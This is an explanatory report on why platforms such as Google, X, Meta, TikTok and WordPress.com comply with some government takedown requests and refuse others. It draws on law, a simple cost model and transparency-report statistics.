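# Why platforms comply with some government takedown requests and refuse others

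## How governments ask platforms to remove content, and what platforms can do

A government removal request is a demand from a state body that an online platform take down or block content. Courts, regulators, police forces and individual officials send these requests to social networks, search engines, blog hosts and app stores. Google has counted 489,007 of them since 2011, naming 5.6 million items, according to its transparency report *Government requests to remove content*. Indian government departments asked platforms to remove 244,000 pieces of content between March and July 2026, according to *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months* (Mishra, 2026). Platforms comply with some requests and refuse others, and their published rules only partly explain why.

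Two examples show the range of government requests. Australia's health practitioner regulator asked Google to remove a post from its blog host, Blogger. It relied on a court order in which the court had found that claims on the blog broke section 116(1)(b) of a Queensland health law. Google removed the post. In January 2025, a police inspector in the Indian city of Satara sent X (formerly Twitter) a notice about a two-year-old post from an account with a few hundred followers. The post called a senior ruling-party politician "useless", and the inspector predicted "serious communal tension". The post was still online that August, when The Japan Times (2025) reported the case. X had listed the post among hundreds of examples in a lawsuit against the Indian government.

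How a platform responds to a request depends a good deal on the route the request takes and on the checks the company runs before it answers. The difference between a proper court order and an official's complaint does not fully explain the outcome. Google said it removed the Australian post under Blogger's own content policy, not because of the order. An official's complaint can also be specific, as when the Satara inspector told X exactly which post he meant.

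### The routes a request can take

Court orders are the most formal route. Google distinguishes orders that name it as the defendant from orders against somebody else that declare certain content unlawful. The second kind does not bind Google, but Google complies with some of these orders voluntarily, out of deference to courts on questions of local law. Statutes let some regulators issue binding demands without going to court. For example, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, sends search engines link deletion notices under the Online Safety Act 2021. A removal order is a request that legally binds the company, whether it comes from a court or a regulator.

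Police notices, such as those used in India, are harder to classify. Indian law offers two routes, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). Section 69A of the Information Technology Act permits blocking orders on specified grounds, and section 79 covers notices about unlawful content. Kerala police used a section 79 notice against posts that, in their view, insulted the Election Commission. The Wire's report on the case explained that a platform that ignores such a notice loses its legal protection for the post. The deadline was then 36 hours, but the government has cut it to three, as Mishra reports. Reuters, in *Why X Referred To Indian Officials As ‘Tom, Dick And Harry’* (2025), quoted X's lawyer complaining that practically any official could now issue removal orders through a government website. The government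 replied that the website only notifies companies of their existing duties. Under either description, the risk of losing legal protection gives the company a strong reason to comply.

In a referral, a state body reports content and asks the platform to check it against the platform's own rules, without claiming legal force. Some governments have set up Internet Referral Units to do this. Officials also contact platform staff they know informally. Google receives some complaints through its public policy team, which deals with governments, and asks officials to put spoken requests in writing. When officials use threats or persuasion in place of a binding order, it is called jawboning.

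Government agencies sometimes send takedown requests that have little to do with their official role. Computer emergency response teams handle cyberattacks, but the Mauritian team asked Google to delist a page that accused the minister of technology of domestic violence, according to Sysadmin Journal's *Mauritius requested Google to remove content involving minister of technology*. Kenya's team sent WordPress.com five demands about two articles on alleged fraud and corruption, arguing that the articles harassed and defamed two businessmen.

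### How a company reviews a request

WordPress.com, one of the largest blog hosts, has a procedure that resembles those at much bigger companies. Its owner, Automattic, publishes the steps in *Government Takedown Demands*.

Staff first check whether they can act on the request. Automattic will not process vague or overly broad demands, and the sender must clearly identify the content. Google applies the same test and sometimes receives requests to remove material "from the Internet", which no single company can do. Staff also check whether the sender is real. Google has published a small collection of forgeries: five German court orders that private individuals had invented, four Peruvian ones, two of which claimed to come from New York, and four Indian ones that threatened to punish Google for failing to comply. In autumn 2026 X received notices in the name of the Delhi Police against two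 Indian digital rights groups and an account that documents blocking orders. X told the Delhi High Court on 6 November that an impostor had sent them (Thapliyal, 2026, *Takedown Notices Sent To IFF, SFLC Were Fake; Complaint Filed Against Impostor*). It had established this through an internal investigation (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Notices purportedly issued at police’s behest for takedown of IFF, SFLC accounts*). A three-hour deadline leaves little time for such checks.

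If a request is clear and genuine, WordPress.com's staff check the content against the company's own policies before they consider any country's law. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it follows the same order in *How we assess reports of content violating local law*. Content that breaks the rules is removed everywhere, without further review. This rules-based removal lets a company act without taking a position on foreign law, but it can frustrate people who make a legal argument. European regulators certify some organisations as trusted flaggers, whose reports of illegal content platforms must prioritise. One flagger in the interview study *There is literally zero funding* (2026) had cited specific laws to platforms and was told that the content did not violate their terms of service. This is one participant's account, but it is consistent with the order the companies publish.

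If content doesn't break the company's own rules, the company then considers local law. Automattic's policy covers content that somebody *alleges* to be illegal under local law, and the company does not promise to determine whether it actually is. For defamation, Automattic requires a court judgment and won't remove content on an allegation alone, as it explained in Techdirt's *Why (Allegedly) Defamatory Content On WordPress.com Doesn't Come Down*. Under its *Legal Guidelines*, it accepts only judgments from US courts or foreign judgments that a US court has recognised. Google has a similar policy on defamation and generally refuses informal letters from agencies.

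Meta has the most elaborate published version of this step. Its lawyers ask whether the request is procedurally valid and whether the content breaks local law. A request that passes then faces a human rights assessment, which covers:

- whether the law itself is clear and protects people against arbitrary use;
- whether the aim is one that international human rights law recognises;
- whether the restriction is necessary, with extra weight for political speech;
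- whether a narrower measure would do;
- what external risks follow, including fines, the blocking of Meta's services and the arrest of employees.

Unlike the others, the last item concerns what a government can do to the company and its people, however strong or weak the legal argument. Meta also warns that a country's law may occasionally require it to depart from this sequence and restrict content automatically. *Blocked, never told why*, by Surya and Usmani, reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 28,000 a year earlier. Staff probably did not weigh necessity and proportionality for each of those items.

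The review ends in one of four responses. One is worldwide removal, the normal result when content breaks the company's rules. Another is geoblocking, which hides content only from users in the country whose law it supposedly breaks. X calls this withholding. *Takedown requests on X against Indian accounts that document online censorship* (2026) notes that, according to X's help page, withholding applies only in the country that made the request. TSPA, a professional association for trust and safety staff, gives the example of criticism of the Thai monarchy, which Thai law prohibits but most companies allow, so it stays visible everywhere except Thailand. On WordPress.com, a blocked visitor sees a notice naming the country and the authority that made the request. Courts and companies still argue about when an order can reach beyond the country that issued it.

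The company can also ask for more information. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre asked Google to investigate eight ads, email accounts and websites. Google acted on five under its own policies and went back to the agency about the other three, partly because it needed the ads' web addresses. Or the company can refuse, as WordPress.com did with the Kenyan demands.

WordPress.com's practice does not always match the formal rule about US courts. It generally geoblocks content when Russia or Turkey demands it, and its parent company, Automattic, explains in its report for early 2025 that this keeps the site "otherwise accessible in the country". A Russian regulator's demand has no more standing in a US court than a Kenyan one, but WordPress.com presumably treats them differently because Russia can and does block whole websites. Automattic says it also pushes back against particularly egregious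 censorship, and WP Tavern's *WordPress.com Defies Marked Increase in Russian Takedown Demands* covers a period when it did.

### What a precise order contains

Legal specificity means how precisely a request names the content, the law it breaks, the issuing authority and the action required. Article 9 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, comes close to a checklist for it. In the text that the Council of the EU published, an order against illegal content must contain at least:

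- the legal basis for the order in EU or national law;
- a statement of reasons that explains why the content is illegal and cites the specific provisions;
- information that identifies the issuing authority;
- clear information for locating the content, such as one or more exact web addresses;
- the means of redress open to the platform and to the user who posted the content;
- where applicable, the authority that should receive the platform's reply.

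The authority must also limit the order's territorial scope to what is strictly necessary. It must send the order to the platform's designated contact point, either in a language the platform has declared or with a translation.

The Australian order over the blog post would do well on the central points, since it concerned a single post and the court had applied a numbered provision. The Satara inspector gave the location of the content, but his reason for removing it was a forecast of unrest. It is easier to specify what to remove than to give a precise reason, which is the part a company's lawyers can test.

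Article 9 requires the platform to tell the authority, without undue delay, whether and when it gave effect to the order, but does not require it to remove anything. The duty to remove comes from the national law behind the order, and the state that issued the order has to enforce it. The platform must also inform the affected user, giving reasons and the possibilities for redress. Indian rules contain no such duty, although a High Court held in 2026 that notifying affected users is essential to natural justice, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026).

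### Safe harbour

Hosts carry far more material than they can read, so most legal systems shield them from liability for what users post. This protection, called a safe harbour, usually comes with conditions. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable as long as it does not know about the illegal content, or acts expeditiously to remove or block it once it does. General awareness that illegal material exists somewhere on the service does not count as knowledge. A notice establishes knowledge only if it lets a diligent host see that a specific item is illegal "without a detailed legal examination". A host that receives such a notice must then act expeditiously to keep its protection.

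Most such laws therefore put a platform at greater legal risk for leaving content up than for taking it down. If the company keeps an unlawful post after a valid notice, it can face the same claims as the person who wrote it. If it deletes a lawful post, the author will seldom find a lawsuit worth the money. European law partly corrects this by requiring platforms to give users reasons for removals and by letting national authorities order them to restore lawful content removed by mistake. The heaviest sanctions still encourage removal. Breaches of the Act can bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, but Peers (2026) describes the threshold for banning a platform as essentially a refusal to remove illegal content.

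The United States is the main exception. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields hosts from most claims over users' posts, even after someone complains. For copyright, however, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes protection conditional on notice and takedown, a system in which the host must act once it learns of specific unlawful content. WordPress.com, which is subject to both laws, waits for a court order when someone alleges defamation. When it received abusive copyright notices against bloggers, it took the posts down first and later sued the senders on the bloggers' behalf, as MediaShift (2013) reported. Because the company and the country are the same in both situations, the liability rule is a plausible cause of the difference, though copyright claims may also be easier to check than claims about someone's reputation.

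### Three explanations, and how to count compliance

One explanation is that platforms carry out requests that are precise and legally sound, and reject the rest. If this explained most decisions, platforms would comply with a well-drafted order from a small country about as often as with one from a large country.

Another explanation is legal reach, a government's power to harm a company through the courts or through the company's staff, revenue or market access. Google complained in its *Our Content Removal Transparency Report for January to June 2021* about new laws that make local employees personally liable for the company's decisions. Indian police visited Twitter's Delhi offices in May 2021 after the company labelled a politician's tweets as manipulated media (Chatham House, 2025). If this explanation is right, platforms would respond differently to equally good requests depending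 on which government sends them.

Platforms also face reputational pressure, meaning the trust they expect to lose among users, advertisers, the press or politicians by complying or refusing. In 2018 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, awarded companies stars for how they handle government takedown requests, and gave WordPress.com a star in every category except notice to users (EFF, 2018). In August 2026 X promised to show users which agency had requested a removal and on what legal ground, according to Free Press Journal's *X Will Publicly Display Government Content Takedown Requests* (2026). Reputation can also push platforms towards removal when nobody wants to be seen hosting the content.

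These explanations are hard to separate because a state with working courts and careful lawyers often has leverage over the company too. Governments also choose which requests to send, so requests from two countries are never a matched sample.

The usual measure is the compliance rate, which is the share of requests, or of the items named in them, that a platform acts on. The two rates can differ widely. For example, three French court orders required Google to delist 115 web addresses from its search engine. Google delisted 78, and the other 37 were already gone, so it complied with all three requests but acted on 68% of the items. Maynard, a former co-author of Google's report, includes content that was already gone in the "removal rate" on the dashboard *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google*, so that rate is 100% here. Google published rates by request until 2019 and has published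 them by item since. Automattic counts a request as successful if at least some of the content came down.

Companies also differ in which removals they count. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison of company reports, which found uneven disclosure of government requests and no common standard. For example, Google records a removal like that of the Australian blog post as a policy removal made in response to a government request. Automattic would put it in a separate column from removals made solely because of the demand, and Meta would not include it in its report on government restrictions.

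## What a platform stands to lose by complying or refusing

Legal specificity, legal reach and reputational pressure are easier to compare if we treat all three as costs. Suppose a company refuses a removal request. Let p be the chance that the government punishes it and F the cost of the punishment, including fines, damages and legal fees. The government might also bar the company from some or all business in the country. Let m be the chance of that and V the value of the market. The expected cost of refusing is then p·F + m·V.

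Complying has costs too. The company may lose the trust of users, advertisers or the press (r), and the user whose post it removed may take legal action (u). A company that cares only about money will comply when

p·F + m·V > r + u

Legal specificity mainly affects p, because a court is more likely to punish a company for ignoring a clear order than an unclear one. It also lowers r and u, because the platform can point to a court order when users object. Legal reach covers F, m and V, and part of p. Reputational pressure is r, which can be negative if the public wants the content removed.

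### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a platform receives a precise court order and, separately, a vague email from an official. In this invented example, the penalty for ignoring either is $200,000. The probability of enforcement is 0.6 for the court order but only 0.01 for the email, which has almost no legal force. Complying with the order costs $5,000 in lost trust and legal exposure. Complying with the email costs $30,000, because users and journalists object more to a company that deletes posts whenever an official asks.

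| Request | Cost of refusing | Cost of complying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise court order | 0.6 × $200,000 = $120,000 | $5,000 | Comply |
| Vague email | 0.01 × $200,000 = $2,000 | $30,000 | Refuse |
| Same email, with a 0.5% risk of losing a $100 million market | $2,000 + 0.005 × $100 million = $502,000 | $30,000 | Comply |

With these figures, the platform should comply with the email if refusing carries more than about a one in 3,600 risk of losing the market. Nobody can reliably estimate a probability that small, so the company has to guess, and officials have an incentive to keep the risk unclear. Market size also matters. If the country were worth only $1 million, a 0.5% risk would add $5,000 to the cost of refusing, and the platform would still refuse.

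A government can also threaten part of a platform's business in a country. Iraqi authorities threatened Meta with advertising bans over Facebook posts that alleged judicial corruption, according to ECDHR's *Platform Compliance in the Middle East*.

The closest thing to a test of this calculation comes from China. *How Allowing a Little Bit of Dissent Helps Control Social Media* examines how three live-streaming platforms responded to 30 unexpected, politically sensitive events. The largest platform censored more keywords and, on average, complied faster. *Why the Chinese Government Needs a Little Bit of Dissent* (ProMarket, 2020), by the same author, describes the trade-off. A platform that delays risks a fine or a temporary shutdown, which often costs a bigger platform more, but it can attract users who are escaping censorship elsewhere. The result fits the calculation, since the largest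 platform has the most to lose. But three companies are a small sample, and because all of them answered to the same government, the study can't show how a foreign company would treat governments with different amounts of power over it.

### Why platforms remove lawful content

The examples so far assume that the company knows how strong each request is, but finding out has a cost, k. In another invented example, half the notices a host receives concern lawful posts. Wrongly removing a post costs the host $100, leaving up an unlawful one costs $2,000, and a proper legal check costs $300. The average cost per notice is then $50 if the host removes everything unread and $1,000 if it ignores every notice. Removing everything is therefore the cheapest option, even though half of the removed posts are lawful.

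More generally, if s is the share of notices aimed at lawful posts, checking pays only when its cost, k, is less than s × (r + u). In the example, checking would pay only if it cost less than $50 or a wrongful removal cost more than $600.

Legal scholars call this kind of over-removal collateral censorship. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, describes it as a private intermediary suppressing other people's speech to avoid liability for it. Writers also censor themselves for fear of lawsuits, so Wu concentrates on how the platform's position differs from the writer's. Someone who accuses a company of fraud may want to get revenge, build a reputation or warn others, while the platform gets a little advertising revenue, which hardly changes if it deletes the post. The writer also knows the facts better than the platform, which has many posts to judge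 and little time. Wu thinks true whistleblowing is especially vulnerable because it is among the riskiest material to host.

*Censorship by Proxy* (Kreimer, 2006) argues that dropping a marginal website is almost always cheaper than hiring a lawyer. Even when the expected costs are equal, a risk-averse company may drop the site as insurance. Kreimer's main example is Pennsylvania, which made about 400 demands that internet providers block sites alleged to contain child pornography. The providers complied with all but one without waiting for a court to rule on the allegation. A federal court later found that they had also blocked around 1.2 million innocent websites. Fear of the law doesn't fully explain their compliance, since few companies would want to be seen resisting a demand to block alleged child pornography.

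The best evidence on the cost of checking takedown requests comes from Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), who surveyed and interviewed 29 online services about copyright notices for *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. One large service said up to fifteen people might examine a difficult request. At another, senior staff met every two weeks to decide whether to "bet the company" by leaving wrongly targeted material up. Four services removed everything senders asked them to.

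Under US copyright law, a platform risks much more by wrongly keeping content up than by wrongly taking it down. A wrongful refusal can cost up to $150,000 per work, while companies' terms of service often limit what users could claim over a wrongful removal. At that maximum, a company whose lawyer is 98% sure that a post is lawful still faces an expected loss of $3,000 if it keeps the post up, so it may remove the post even after a careful check.

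Government requests differ from copyright notices in ways that could make a platform either more or less willing to comply. Keller and Leerssen's *Facts and Where to Find Them* reports that Google received more than 108 million copyright removal notices for web search in six months, over 200 times the number of government requests it had received since 2011. Google can therefore spend far more time on each government request. But a government can block Google in a whole country, which a film studio can't do.

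Keller and Leerssen call over-removal a constant by-product of notice-and-takedown systems, and their examples include videos of police brutality in Ecuador. They also note that a platform can avoid conflict with governments by writing rules that prohibit more speech than the law does. Keller has since argued that platforms may do more than regulations require because "it's worth it to stay out of trouble" (cited in Haylamaz, *Compliance Over Freedom*, 2024).

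A specific notice lowers k, because staff don't have to hunt for the content or work out the legal claim. The services in the copyright interviews named location as the most common weak point in notices. Staff at one service made up to six attempts to find the material, and 7% to 8% of the requests it received were for material it didn't host. A specific notice also raises p. Under US copyright law, much as under the Digital Services Act, a notice that doesn't identify the location of the material doesn't establish that the company knew of it.

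Easier checking and greater legal risk should both make platforms more likely to remove unlawful content. When the content is lawful, easier checking helps its author, but greater legal risk hurts them. The worst notice for an author is probably one that combines an exact web address with a false factual claim, because the platform can find the post in seconds but can't easily disprove the claim.

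### Exit, voice and loyalty

Platforms can do more than obey or refuse. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman analysed how people leave, complain or stay loyal when an organisation lets them down. *What Transparency Reports Can Tell Us about Platform Engagement* (Bruns, 2024) summarises a talk in which Sergei Pashakhin applied the idea to platforms in countries that are becoming more autocratic. A platform can leave the country, speak out against the state's actions or cooperate with the regime.

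In the cost model, exit means giving up V voluntarily, so that the government can no longer threaten to take it away. The company loses little by leaving a small market and a lot by leaving a large one. Voice, which includes suing and publishing the government's demands, may lower the risk of punishment if officials dislike the attention, or raise it if they feel humiliated. Loyalty costs r + u. A company can combine these options, for instance by hiding a post in one country while suing that country's government over the order.

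Pashakhin expected platforms to receive more requests from autocratising states than from democracies and to comply with fewer of them. Reports from Google, Meta and Twitter for 2013 to 2022 supported both expectations, although compliance was mostly below 50% everywhere. The reason for the lower compliance with autocratising states is unclear. Their governments may send weaker requests, or platforms may lose more trust by obeying them.

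In *The Great Wall of Silence*, Brito Vieira argues that Hirschman's scheme of exit, voice and loyalty neglects silence, which matters a great deal under authoritarian rule. The article is about politics within such regimes, but a platform can be silent too. If it removes a post without telling the author or the public who asked, it avoids much of the damage to its reputation.

Users can also leave a platform, but leaving becomes harder as the platform grows, because their friends would have to leave too. *Institutional Change on Digital Platforms* makes this argument in a reworking of Hirschman. The argument implies that the largest platforms have the least to fear from annoyed users. An opinion piece in The Moscow Times (2021) makes the same point about Facebook, whose monthly users rose from 1.86 billion at the end of 2016 to 2.89 billion in mid-2021 despite the scandals of those years.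 The piece concludes that companies learned to care much more about governments than about the public.

That claim is too strong as a general rule, because advertisers and politicians also contribute to r, and total user numbers are a poor measure of trust. Among the copyright services, those that depended on loyal communities were more willing to reject notices, as one would expect if r still matters where users can leave.

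### Objections to the model

Some people who made these decisions deny that government pressure drove them. Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of site integrity, wrote in the Knight Institute's *Getting the Facts Straight* (2023) about the surreal experience of "learning that my decisions are not my own" from a federal judge and members of Congress, among others. In the copyright interviews, legal staff said they felt obliged to resist abusive notices, partly to keep users' goodwill and partly because they believed in free expression, which is some evidence that principles matter.

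If we include principles in r by saying that a principled company counts complying as a loss, the model can explain any refusal by concluding that r must have been high. The model is useful only if somebody estimates the losses before looking at the decision.

The model also wrongly treats each request as separate. After Twitter gave in to Turkey under Elon Musk, a New York Times reporter said that Musk had provided "a blueprint for repressive governments everywhere". Reason's *Don't Blame Elon Musk for Turkey's Authoritarian Twitter Censorship* replied that the blueprint already existed, because other social media bosses had given in before. Both sides accept that governments learn from concessions. If one removal invites ten more demands, a platform that complies loses much more than r + u for a single post. Similarly, a government is unlikely to close a market over one refused request,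 so it is more realistic to treat m as the risk from repeated refusals.

Departments within a platform can also disagree about these risks. In an internal memo from December 2020, *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a departing Facebook employee wrote that the company's public policy and communications teams often blocked changes that could harm powerful politicians. The memo quotes a former security chief's complaint that a single policy organisation both wrote the platform's rules and kept governments happy. A colleague commented that Twitter separated these jobs. Which department decides may therefore matter as much as the size of the potential losses, because the staff who hear an official's threats are not the ones who handle users' complaints.

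Two former members of Facebook's policy staff, Katie Harbath and Matt Perault, gave a similar account to the Knight Institute (2023). They described constant jawboning, or informal pressure, by officials, often directed at junior employees who felt less able to refuse than a chief executive would. Facebook still declined to remove altered videos of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who afterwards made vague threats about taxes and antitrust. Harbath and Perault also found it hard to tell which changes the company made because of government threats and which because of public criticism. If insiders can't separate the two, outsiders will need carefully chosen comparisons to do so.

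### What each explanation predicts

A precise order from a powerful democracy against plainly illegal content is a poor test, because all three explanations imply that the platform will comply. Compliance rates can also mislead if governments hold back requests that they expect to fail. The explanations differ most in these cases:

- If legal specificity drives decisions, a powerful country's vague email should fail. In an experiment with test notices, adding an exact address and a legal basis should change the outcome.
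- If legal reach drives decisions, compliance should jump when a government makes local staff liable or threatens to block the service, even if its requests get no better.
- If reputational pressure drives decisions, publicity should change the outcome while the law and the sender stay the same. Press coverage should protect political criticism and speed up the removal of sexual images posted without consent. Platforms should also comply more readily with requests that users will never hear about.
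- If checking costs cause over-removal, platforms should remove more lawful posts when deadlines shorten or the number of notices grows, whoever sends them.

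## What company transparency reports show

Indian courts and government agencies sent Google 4,006 removal requests between January and June 2026, naming 65,091 items. Only Russia and South Korea sent more. Google publishes its response to each item, and Free Press Journal's *Digital Content Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives four of the totals:

- Google removed 19,883 items because they violated local law.
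- It removed 1,415 under its own policies.
- It took no action on 19,402.
- It did not have enough information to act on 17,473.

Google removed 21,298 items, about 33% of those India asked it to remove. For more than a quarter of the requested items, Google had too little information to decide, so these were not refusals. Excluding them, the removal rate was about 45%.

The four totals add up to 58,173, which leaves 6,918 items unaccounted for. According to Maynard, Google's dataset also has outcomes for content that was already gone and content that Google could not find. The missing items probably belong in those two categories. If so, Google actually decided whether to remove 40,700 items, and it removed 52% of them.

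| Items counted | Number | Removed | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item India named | 65,091 | 21,298 | 33% |
| All except those with too little information | 47,618 | 21,298 | 45% |
| Only those Google removed or chose to leave up | 40,700 | 21,298 | 52% |

Counting only the demands Google understood raises its compliance rate for India from 33% to 52%, though Google's behaviour is the same. The 33% rate measures how much of what India asked for it got, while the 52% rate measures how often Google agrees with India once it understands the demand.

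Precision matters because Google can't act on a request that is too vague, and it gives one with no web address as an example. If India had supplied the missing details for all 17,473 items, and Google had treated them like the rest, about 7,800 more would have come down. The real number would probably be lower, since an official who leaves out the address is unlikely to have taken much care over the legal argument. Even among the items it could find and judge, Google left up almost as many as it removed.

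Police sent 2,870 of the requests, or 72%, and courts sent only 695. Defamation was cited in 2,130. Courts and other agencies together sent only 1,136 requests, so at least 994 of the defamation requests came from police. Google generally refuses informal letters from agencies about defamation, but a platform that ignores an Indian police notice can lose its safe harbour. Google's answers to the police requests about defamation would therefore be a good test of whether legal reach can outweigh its usual standard. Researchers could run this test because Google's public data break down outcomes by requester and by stated reason.

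Newspaper comparisons between countries have the same problem with denominators. ITWeb Africa's *Google rejects Kenya’s content removal demands* reported that Google had declined 26 of the 42 items Kenya asked it to remove, or 62%, and presented this as firm resistance. If "declined" covers only items on which Google took no action, the Indian figure is 30%, and Google declined Kenya's requests about twice as often. If it covers everything Google didn't remove, the Indian figure is 67%, and Kenya's requests succeeded slightly more often than India's.

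### Agreement and influence

A platform that removes a post after a government request may be enforcing its own rules rather than complying with the request. Automattic reports the two kinds of removal separately for Tumblr, which it owns. Tumblr received 171 government requests between January and June 2025. Automattic removed content for violating Tumblr's policies in 85% of cases and solely because of the demand in 4%. It presumably removed nothing in the remaining 11%.

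A combined compliance rate of 89% would overstate how readily Tumblr does what governments ask. In 85% of the requests, the government pointed out something that Tumblr already prohibits, as any user could have done. Governments got Tumblr to remove something that its own rules allowed in only 4% of requests.

The 4% is a minimum, because staff can apply the rules to a post only after somebody notices it. South Korean agencies named 3,510 sites in just 24 requests, and without those requests Tumblr might have taken months to find the sites or missed them altogether. The company also decides for itself what its rules cover. Treating an unclear case as a rule violation is more comfortable than admitting to obeying a foreign government, so a few of the rules-based removals may really be concessions. The share of requests in which a government made a difference lies somewhere between 4% and 89%,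 a range that a single compliance rate would hide.

WordPress.com removed content solely on demand in response to about seven requests, roughly five from Russia and two from Turkey. None came from the other ten countries in the table. Russia and Turkey are also the two governments whose demands WordPress.com generally meets by geoblocking, but the Russian removals are weak evidence that legal reach explains the pattern. Russia sent 97 of the 171 requests, so it would account for about four of the seven if every request had the same small chance of success.

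Turkey stands out more because two of its four requests succeeded. But two of the four were court orders, and Automattic recorded no court orders from any other country. If those were the two that succeeded, their legal form would explain the result just as well as Turkey's power over the company. Four requests are too few to tell which explanation is right.

TikTok's *Government Removal Requests Report* (2023) shows that TikTok, like Meta, checks content against its own rules and then against local law. Malaysia's requests in the first half of 2024 covered 8,836 items, according to World of Buzz's *Malaysia tops list of governments worldwide for most requests*. TikTok acted on 2,229 of them under its guidelines and 5,296 under local law, and took no action on the other 1,311.

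For Bangladesh, DigiBangla Tech's *TikTok Tightens Tolerance* (2025) reports 1,319 items in government requests to TikTok in the second quarter of 2025. TikTok removed 138 under its guidelines and 1,062 under local law. The article describes the other 119 as "deactivated due to non-compliance", but the Malaysian figures list "not actioned" in that position, so TikTok probably left them up. Its compliance rate was 91% if it did and 100% if it removed them.

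| Platform and government | Unit | Removed under the platform's rules | Removed under local law or solely on demand | Not removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, India, January to June 2026 | 65,091 items | 2% | 31% | 67% |
| TikTok, Malaysia, January to June 2024 | 8,836 items | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| TikTok, Bangladesh, April to June 2025 | 1,319 items | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| Tumblr, all governments, January to June 2025 | 171 requests | 85% | 4% | 11% |

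TikTok's overall rate for Malaysia, 85%, is close to Tumblr's 89%, but TikTok removed content mostly under Malaysian law, while Tumblr relied mostly on its own rules. Malaysian authorities also sent Tumblr 15 requests, and all 15 led to removals under Tumblr's rules. Perhaps Malaysia sends the two companies different kinds of complaint, or perhaps Tumblr's rules cover more of what it objects to. Outsiders can't check because, as The Vibes noted, TikTok gave no details of the content Malaysia had asked it to restrict in 2023.

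TikTok's published compliance rate for Malaysia is 86%, according to World of Buzz, which is slightly higher than the rate for items alone. Malaysia also reported 2,822 accounts, and TikTok took no action against 319 of them. Counting accounts and items together gives 86.0%, which is presumably how TikTok calculated the figure. This method counts a prolific critic's account the same as a single video, although deleting the account removes everything that person has posted.

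### Binding orders, referrals and expert notices

If legal force drives decisions, platforms should comply with binding orders more often than with other requests, but few companies publish enough data to check this. Urman and Makhortykh (2023), in *How transparent are transparency reports?*, compared 13 reports from ten large companies against the Santa Clara Principles, a set of disclosure standards written by academics and human rights groups. Google and Twitter separated court orders from other government requests in every country, though Twitter gave more detail for the United States than elsewhere. Meta, Snapchat and Reddit did so only for the United States.

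X publishes separate figures for one kind of binding order, the terrorist content removal orders that authorities in EU member states can issue to platforms under a 2021 regulation. X commits to withholding the content across the EU within an hour of receiving a "valid and properly scoped" request. In 2025 it received 15 removal orders, acted against three accounts and twelve posts, and refused none.

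All three explanations predict that a platform will obey orders like these, so the 100% rate is weak evidence for any of them. It is also unclear whether X would count an order it considered invalid.

X also reported bringing four administrative or judicial review proceedings that year, and six accounts or pieces of content were restored as a result of such proceedings. X doesn't match the proceedings to particular orders, but the figures are consistent with X hiding content at once and challenging the orders afterwards. A company that wants to resist an order has little alternative when it has only an hour to respond.

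The 15 orders are also a tiny part of X's enforcement against extremism. In the same year, users in the EU filed 4,351 appeals against X's decisions under its own policy on violent and hateful entities, and X reversed its decision in 450 cases. Judging the EU's influence on extremist content by the orders alone would miss nearly everything X removes, including anything it removes because it wrote its rules to anticipate what regulators want.

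X's broader figures combine orders with other requests. In its report for the first half of 2024, the first full one since Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, X gave a compliance rate of 79% for Japan and 68% for Turkey. These rates don't show which government X concedes more to, because they leave out what each one asked X to remove. Turkey's rate is lower even though its government has pushed the company hard, which a simple account based on legal reach wouldn't predict. But if Turkey asks mostly for the removal of political criticism and Japan mostly for the removal of advertisements for illegal goods, Turkey's 68% is the bigger concession.

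Companies publish very little about referrals. One of the fullest accounts comes from NASK, a Polish state research institute with a team that looks for disinformation and reports it to platforms. According to *Reakcja platform społecznościowych na zgłoszenia w 2025 roku* (Kaczmarczyk, Popadiak et al., 2026), platforms removed 12% of the 46,511 items reported in 2025, "moderated" 68% and rejected 20%.

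The compliance rate in NASK's data is 12% if only permanent removal counts and 80% if any action does. The difference comes from the middle category, moderated content. NASK counts a post as moderated if the platform labels it, attaches a user-written correction or cuts part of a video. Suspended accounts also count as moderated, while permanently deleted accounts count as removed. The rejected group also includes every report that received no answer within two weeks.

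Platforms rejected 61% of NASK's reports in the first quarter and 16% in the last. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues attribute much of this change to two large influence campaigns, known as Overload and Undercut, whose accounts NASK reported in bulk and platforms suspended. Because the mix of reports changed, the fall in rejections doesn't necessarily mean that platforms became more cooperative.

Platforms rejected a fifth of NASK's referrals and X rejected none of the 15 EU orders it received, as one would expect if platforms comply more often with binding requests. But the subject of the reports could also explain the difference, because much disinformation is legal and supporting terrorism breaks every large platform's rules.

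Comparing expert notices with ordinary ones is another way to judge the value of a well-prepared complaint. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms publish how often they act on reports of illegal content from ordinary users and from expert "trusted flaggers". *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), an analysis by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, calculated the number of actions per 100 reported items in the second half of 2025.

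| Platform | Actions per 100 items reported by users | Actions per 100 items reported by trusted flaggers |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 9 | 3 |
| Instagram | 19 | 15 |
| Pinterest | 17 | 96 |

Legal specificity is not enough to secure removal everywhere, because the trusted flaggers did worse on Facebook and Instagram. Part of the reason may be that their reports to Facebook mostly concerned scams, which could be harder to judge than other material. The number of reports is also small, at about 366 a month for Facebook. Neither group is a government, but a careful notice from a certified expert evidently does not guarantee removal without a binding order.

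### Requests, items and restrictions

Readers of these reports often confuse requests with the items named in them. TechTRP reported that a Malaysian deputy minister did so while defending her government. TikTok had listed 1,862 government requests and 6,231 items, and she attributed the difference to requests from people outside government. The simpler explanation is that Malaysian officials named three or four items in a typical request. TikTok acted on 88% of the items.

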